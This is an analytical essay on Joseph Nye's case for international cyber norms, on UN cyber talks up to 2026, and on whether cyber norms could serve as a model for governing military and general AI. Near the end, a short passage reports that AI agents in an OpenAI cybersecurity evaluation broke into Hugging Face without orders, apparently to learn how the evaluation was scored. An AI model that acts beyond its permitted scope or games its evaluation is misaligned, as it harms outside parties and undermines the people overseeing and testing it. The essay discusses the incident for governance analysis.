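Skeptics argue that a government has little reason to follow a norm when it sees others benefit from breaking it without penalty. Their best evidence is from December 2015, when the UN General Assembly endorsed the eleven norms, which Russia had helped to write. That same month, Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid and left roughly 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. According to a 2021 article in The Foreign Service Journal, the magazine of American diplomats, breaking a norm brings no UN sanctions unless the act also violates international law. Much of the behavior that the norms condemn still benefits the governments that engage in it.

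Nye had supplied some evidence for this view himself. In his 2017 paper he wrote that no one had raised the Ukrainian blackout as a possible violation of the norms. In the podcast he said that the United States had failed to retaliate against Russia's interference in the 2016 election strongly enough to deter a repetition.

Nye answered the skeptics in "The End of Cyber-Anarchy?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January/February 2022). Unanswered violations can weaken norms, he wrote, but "they do not render them irrelevant". A norm sets an expectation that other states can hold the violator to. It also makes a response look legitimate and helps the victim find allies to join in.

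Nye thought norms need deterrence alongside them. He compared cyberattacks to ordinary crime, which no government expects to eliminate. Police punish some offenders, but patrols, locks and a general sense of right and wrong also reduce crime. In cyberspace, governments can threaten punishment, harden their systems so that attacks are less worthwhile, and build ties that would make an attacker suffer from the damage too. Each method has limits. For example, economic ties with the United States may restrain China but not North Korea, which has almost none.

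Nye wanted Washington to say exactly which limits it would defend, and to answer violations with sanctions or quieter measures such as freezing the bank accounts of Russian oligarchs. Elsewhere in the Foreign Affairs article he is less strict, borrowing an image of neighbors who warn a drunken party that they will call the police if the noise gets too loud. They want the music turned down but don't expect it to stop. The two approaches conflict slightly, because a precise norm is easier to invoke but a limit on total damage is closer to what a government can enforce. Nye also saw that naming protected targets may suggest that everything else is fair game. President Biden took that risk in June 2021, when he gave President Putin a list of 16 types of infrastructure that Russia should leave alone. Months later, Nye could not tell how much effect the list had had.

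I find Nye's logic persuasive, since a law against theft remains a law even when people steal. But his argument is difficult to test, because he can count obedience as success and treat a violation as mere weakening. One fair test is whether victims and their allies appeal to the norms when they respond to an attack. Their responses did change after 2015. When the European Union condemned the Viasat attack in 2022, it said that Russia had acted against expectations that all UN members, Russia included, had set for responsible behavior. No one had made that case after the Ukrainian grid was attacked. This is evidence that the norms have become a common standard for judging states, but much weaker evidence that they restrain states, because the condemnation did not stop Russia's operations.

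Nye kept pressing the commission's first norm even after the invasion. In *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (July 2022), a Council on Foreign Relations task force declared that the era of the open global internet was over. In an additional comment printed in the report, which two other members joined, Nye accepted that this might be true but said the group "could go further" on norms, citing the protection of the internet's core infrastructure as an example. He argued that adversaries still need to communicate, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States and its enemies had worked out rules out of self-interest.

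### The talks since 2025

A second UN working group ended in July 2025 with an agreement to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. This first standing UN forum on the subject held its first full session in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* credits the states with agreeing on a permanent institution at a time when many international talks were breaking down. But states still disagree about what should follow from the eleven norms the new body took over. Some want to carry out the existing norms, while others want new binding obligations, and because decisions require consensus, any state can block a decision.

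Russia still wants a treaty. At the July session, its delegation stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account. At an organizational session in March, Russia and Iran had also insisted that the thematic groups decide everything by consensus, including their agendas, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). Those groups, where most of the detailed discussion should happen, are due to meet for the first time from December 7 to 11, 2026.

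The commission's founders wanted outsiders in the talks, but member states have now blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to take part. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, records complaints about this from Canada, Norway and Italy. Other states replied that the agreed rules allow such objections.

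Recent assessments of the norms are not encouraging. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that new technology and the rivalry between great powers have outpaced the effort to develop norms. Devanny and Laudrain (2026), in *Cyber Statecraft and the Middle Ground*, observe that many states negotiate voluntary standards while running their own cyber operations. They advise Western governments to put cooperation with individual countries, small groups and regional bodies ahead of the UN process.

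Nye might have agreed with part of that, since he had warned in 2018 against relying too heavily on any one institution. But he expected like-minded states to agree on norms first and others to join later. Devanny and Laudrain studied Brazil, India and South Africa, three of the countries that would have to join. They recommend offering such countries practical benefits, like help with their cyber defenses, and spending less effort on persuading them to accept Western norms.

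## Did Nye see cyber norms as a model for governing AI?

Judging by his known statements, Nye probably did not see cyber norms as a model for governing AI. He discussed AI in a 2018 talk, a 2021 book review and a 2024 column, and the precedents he named in the column were nuclear. Others have proposed applying cyber norms to AI.

### The 2018 talk

On September 20, 2018, Nye spoke about AI at the Harvard Faculty Club, at an event hosted by the Michael Dukakis Institute. According to the institute's *Professor Joseph Nye addressed the problem of norms for AI*, he thought that AI was leading to autonomous warfare and that there should be a treaty to control it. He also suggested international institutions to monitor different countries' AI programs.

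In the same period, Nye argued against a cyber treaty, partly because nobody could verify compliance. AI programs are also software, so the institutions he suggested would have faced much the same difficulty.

The evidence for what Nye said in the talk is thin, though. The organizers paraphrased his remarks on AI norms in two sentences. *Highlights of the AIWS Conference 2018*, their second account, repeats those sentences almost word for word, so it isn't independent evidence. The institute had posted a video of Nye on cyber norms that January, but no recording of the AI talk seems to be public. The organizers also used "norms" in their title but wrote about a treaty in the text, which suggests they didn't distinguish the two as carefully as Nye did, and he may have said something more guarded than they reported.

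### Doubts about AI arms control

Three years later Nye reviewed *The Age of AI*, a book by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In the review, *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), he expected AI to make wars more intense and less predictable, because machines would act faster than people could step in and each side would be tempted to strike first. He thought these risks should push governments to negotiate limits, but he was unsure what form they could take. Swarms of drones are harder to verify than nuclear and conventional weapons, which are large and countable, and the algorithms guiding the drones are harder still. He also asked whether weapons that learn might evolve in ways that evade the limits.

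These are close to his two objections to a cyber treaty. Those objections led him to propose norms against attacking certain targets, and in the review he moves in a similar direction. He thought AI had too many civilian uses for governments to restrain it in general, but that they might still limit what militaries let it do. In particular, he thought they should keep automatic decisions away from nuclear weapons.

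Nye didn't point out the resemblance or mention the commission or the UN norms. Someone who had never worked on cyber could have reached the same conclusion, since limiting how a technology is used is an obvious fallback when it is too useful to ban.

### The nuclear precedents

Nye's fullest statement on AI and security is a 2024 column, "AI and National Security", which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Artificial intelligence and national security*. He wrote it after that summer's meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, which he had helped found in the 1980s and which includes former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists. The column is the first piece in *Intelligent Defense* (2024), the group's collection of papers from the meeting.

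Near the end he turned to nuclear history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has 191 members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspects national energy programs to confirm that they are peaceful. In 1978, in the middle of the Cold War, the leading nuclear suppliers agreed to hold back exports of their most sensitive facilities and know-how. Nye wrote that such a precedent "suggests some paths for AI", but he added that the technologies differ in obvious ways and didn't say which paths he meant.

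The last example came from Nye's own career, so it isn't surprising that he turned to a method he had seen work. He was running American non-proliferation policy in 1978. In a 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, he gave much of the credit for the small number of nuclear states to a related policy of leaving plutonium in spent reactor fuel. There are nine nuclear states today, and some people in the 1970s had predicted dozens.

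Export restraint is probably the easiest of the three to apply to AI. In the same column Nye describes American controls on China's access to advanced chips and to the Dutch machines that make them. But the 1978 precedent is attractive because the suppliers agreed on restraint despite their rivalry. AI has no such agreement, and one rival imposes the chip controls on the other.

Nye was not hopeful about arms control for AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI, but he reported little optimism at Aspen. More than a decade of UN diplomacy had failed to produce a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

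Nye was also gloomier about biological weapons in his AI column than in his cyber writing. In the cyber writing, he used the Biological Weapons Convention to show that a taboo can restrain states even when nobody can verify compliance. In the AI column, he recalled that countries accepted the ban in 1972 partly because they thought the weapons useless, since a disease could spread back to the attacker's own side. He warned that someone might use synthetic biology to design a weapon that kills one group and spares another. If the ban held because the weapons seemed useless, it is weaker evidence that norms can restrain states from doing things they find useful, whether in cyberspace or in AI.

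### Did he ever connect the two?

No text has been found in which Nye recommends cyber norms as a model for AI. He did write about how AI affects cybersecurity. In *The End of Cyber Anarchy* he lists AI among the developments that give attackers more targets, and in the 2024 column he says AI can help defenders inspect code and help attackers weaken it. That column mentions cyberattacks as the subject of an earlier Aspen meeting but doesn't mention cyber norms.

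Other sources where Nye might have linked cyber norms to AI governance are no more helpful. His piece in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Rapid Technological Change and Its Impact on U.S. National Security Strategy* (2023) is a column called "Not Destined for War". The Project Syndicate interview about his memoir covers neither AI nor cyber norms. In the Rhodes Trust's October 2024 oral history, *Joseph Nye*, he mentions AI as something younger scholars will have to deal with.

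Nye came closest to a general rule in *The End of Cyber Anarchy*, where he wrote that the record of norms in other fields "should dispel the notion that this issue and this time are different". He was drawing on older fields to give advice about cyberspace, though a reader could extend the point to AI. He had a natural occasion to do so himself in 2024, but he chose nuclear examples. A passage in the memoir or a recording of the 2018 talk could still change this conclusion.

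### Who does draw the link

The most direct attempt comes from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) examines how the norms of responsible state behavior in cyberspace might translate to military AI, looking for lessons on cooperation, accountability and building confidence between states. She starts from norms for governments, whereas the commission had also wanted norms for companies and individuals.

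The UN framework on cyber security has five parts: threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries that lack expertise. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* also points out that governing the overlap between AI and cyber security doesn't clearly fit into this framework. If the framework doesn't clearly cover AI in cyber operations, the use of AI closest to its subject, it is unlikely to cover AI in general without a good deal of rewriting.

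Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, borrowed a concept from Nye but not the cyber norms. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecasts a regime complex for AI, the kind of loose structure that Nye had described for cyberspace ten years earlier. The paper lists three advantages: different institutions can work on different problems, membership can vary with the issue, and governments can begin with voluntary norms while treaties remain out of reach. But it also uses cyberspace as a "cautionary tale" of how quarrels among major powers can fragment governance. States unhappy with one body can turn to another or set up a rival.

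In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. The Carnegie authors thought the search for any such single institution had faded within a year. They were moving toward Nye's cyber concept, but a few months later Nye himself was citing the IAEA.

The project most closely related to the cyber commission is the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which is also Dutch. The Dutch foreign ministry initiated it, and Tim Sweijs, scientific adviser to its secretariat, is research director at HCSS, the think tank that helped run the cyber commission. The AI commission produced guidelines for states, militaries and industry in 2025, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the final report of a 2026 conference on military AI partly reflects them.

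In a footnote to CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), Sweijs and his colleague Sofia Romansky cite the cyber commission's method as an example of how to spread norms. A state could accept some of the eight norms and reject others, which showed where governments agreed. The footnote shows that an adviser to the military commission knew the cyber commission's work, but not that the military commission took it as a precedent.

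In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) of RAND, an American research organization, compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. The most useful comparison depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, the nuclear model may suit it. If the risks are minimal, something like internet governance may be enough. If AI is dangerous and also easy to obtain, it looks more like genetic engineering. Vermeer's internet case, however, is about managing a shared network, not about norms against cyberattacks.

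### Could anyone verify AI norms?

Nye never compared cyber and AI governance point by point, and the analysis from here on should not be taken for his view.

For cyberspace, Nye proposed forbidding attacks on certain targets instead of banning weapons. This approach also works for AI when the norm concerns the effects of using a system. For example, a norm against attacking hospitals applies equally when AI carries out the attack.

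It works badly when the norm concerns who made the decision. In an example from Nye's 2024 column, Russian forces jam Ukrainian signals, so the Ukrainians program some devices to decide for themselves when to fire. From the outside, such a strike may look the same as one a soldier ordered. heise online reports a recommendation that militaries document how they reach decisions when they use automated weapons. Those records could show who made the decision, but only if the military is willing to share them.

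A list of forbidden targets also doesn't address a system that is dangerous before anyone decides to use it. To keep developers from building something they can't control, a norm has to apply to development.

AI may be easier to check than cyber weapons. A small team can write malicious code on ordinary computers, but training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialized chips. Vermeer found that effective governance mostly focuses on physical things, since information is much harder to control. Sweijs and Romansky likewise think that because AI combines hardware and software, inspectors can either examine a system's technical features or monitor its use.

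Nye's nuclear examples may be a better guide than his cyber work to controlling how companies and states build large models, while his cyber work may be more useful for controlling what they do with those models. Even for controlling development, the nuclear examples have limits, because a finished model is a file that people can copy, and counting chips doesn't show what anyone trained on them.

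### Companies, and acts nobody ordered

The cyber comparison is stronger on the role of companies. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the beginning, while private firms run most of the internet and develop most advanced AI. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that companies make important design choices about weapons long before a military deploys them. A body like the commission, which gave companies both seats and duties, suits this situation better than talks among diplomats.

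France has already tried a similar approach with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on November 9, eight years after the French call on cyberspace. Like that call, it is voluntary, and both states and companies signed it. The text, which the Dutch government also published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

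The signatories' promises differ from the commission's norms, most of which are rules against attacking or tampering with someone else's systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise shutdown mechanisms for their own systems. The call also provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. Six countries and ten companies signed, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The United States also stayed out of the 2018 call at first and joined three years later, so these absences may not be permanent.

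An incident from July 2026 shows why promises about one's own systems matter. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had ordered them to. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI arguably broke the commission's norm against offensive operations by non-state actors. It is a non-state actor, and the agents it was running went outside its network, which is enough under the commission's definition. But the commission was thinking of companies that choose to hack back, and it is a stretch to say that a company engages in an operation it neither planned nor knew about. The agents themselves can hardly be the "actors", since they have no reputation to lose and no government to answer to.

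The second half of the norm, under which states should prevent and respond to private attacks, fits better because a government can act without settling whose intention was behind the attack. The norm on developers is also closer to the problem, since it requires reasonable care. But it covers products on which the stability of cyberspace depends, and a system under test may not be a product. An AI version would need to make whoever runs an agent explicitly responsible for what it does, including during tests. The shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts in the 2026 Paris Call go some way toward this, but neither amounts to accepting responsibility for the damage.

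### Is there enough time?

If states adjust to AI at the twenty-year pace Nye described to CyberWire, they will be ready in the early 2040s, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2024 he reported estimates that artificial general intelligence, meaning machines much smarter than people, was anywhere from a few years to a few decades away. Many forecasts are now at the short end of that range. The twenty-year comparison, which Nye used to ask for patience with cyber norms, is therefore a reason to worry about AI. He didn't use it to ask for patience with AI, and his main conclusion from the Aspen meeting was that governments had to move faster.

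The twenty years might overstate the problem, because the commission wrote its eight norms in under three years. Getting powerful states to accept norms, and then to keep them when they would gain by breaking them, takes longer. Sweijs and Romansky, following Martha Finnemore's work, describe a tipping point at which enough important actors have accepted a norm for others to follow. Only a few countries and companies can build the most advanced AI, so the number needed for an AI norm might be small.

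But those few have strong reasons to hold out. The Carnegie authors expect competition among major powers and among leading companies to hinder regulation. Diplomacy is also at an early stage. The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva security policy center GCSP, suggests that these exchanges could lead to a single permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to work on norms together.
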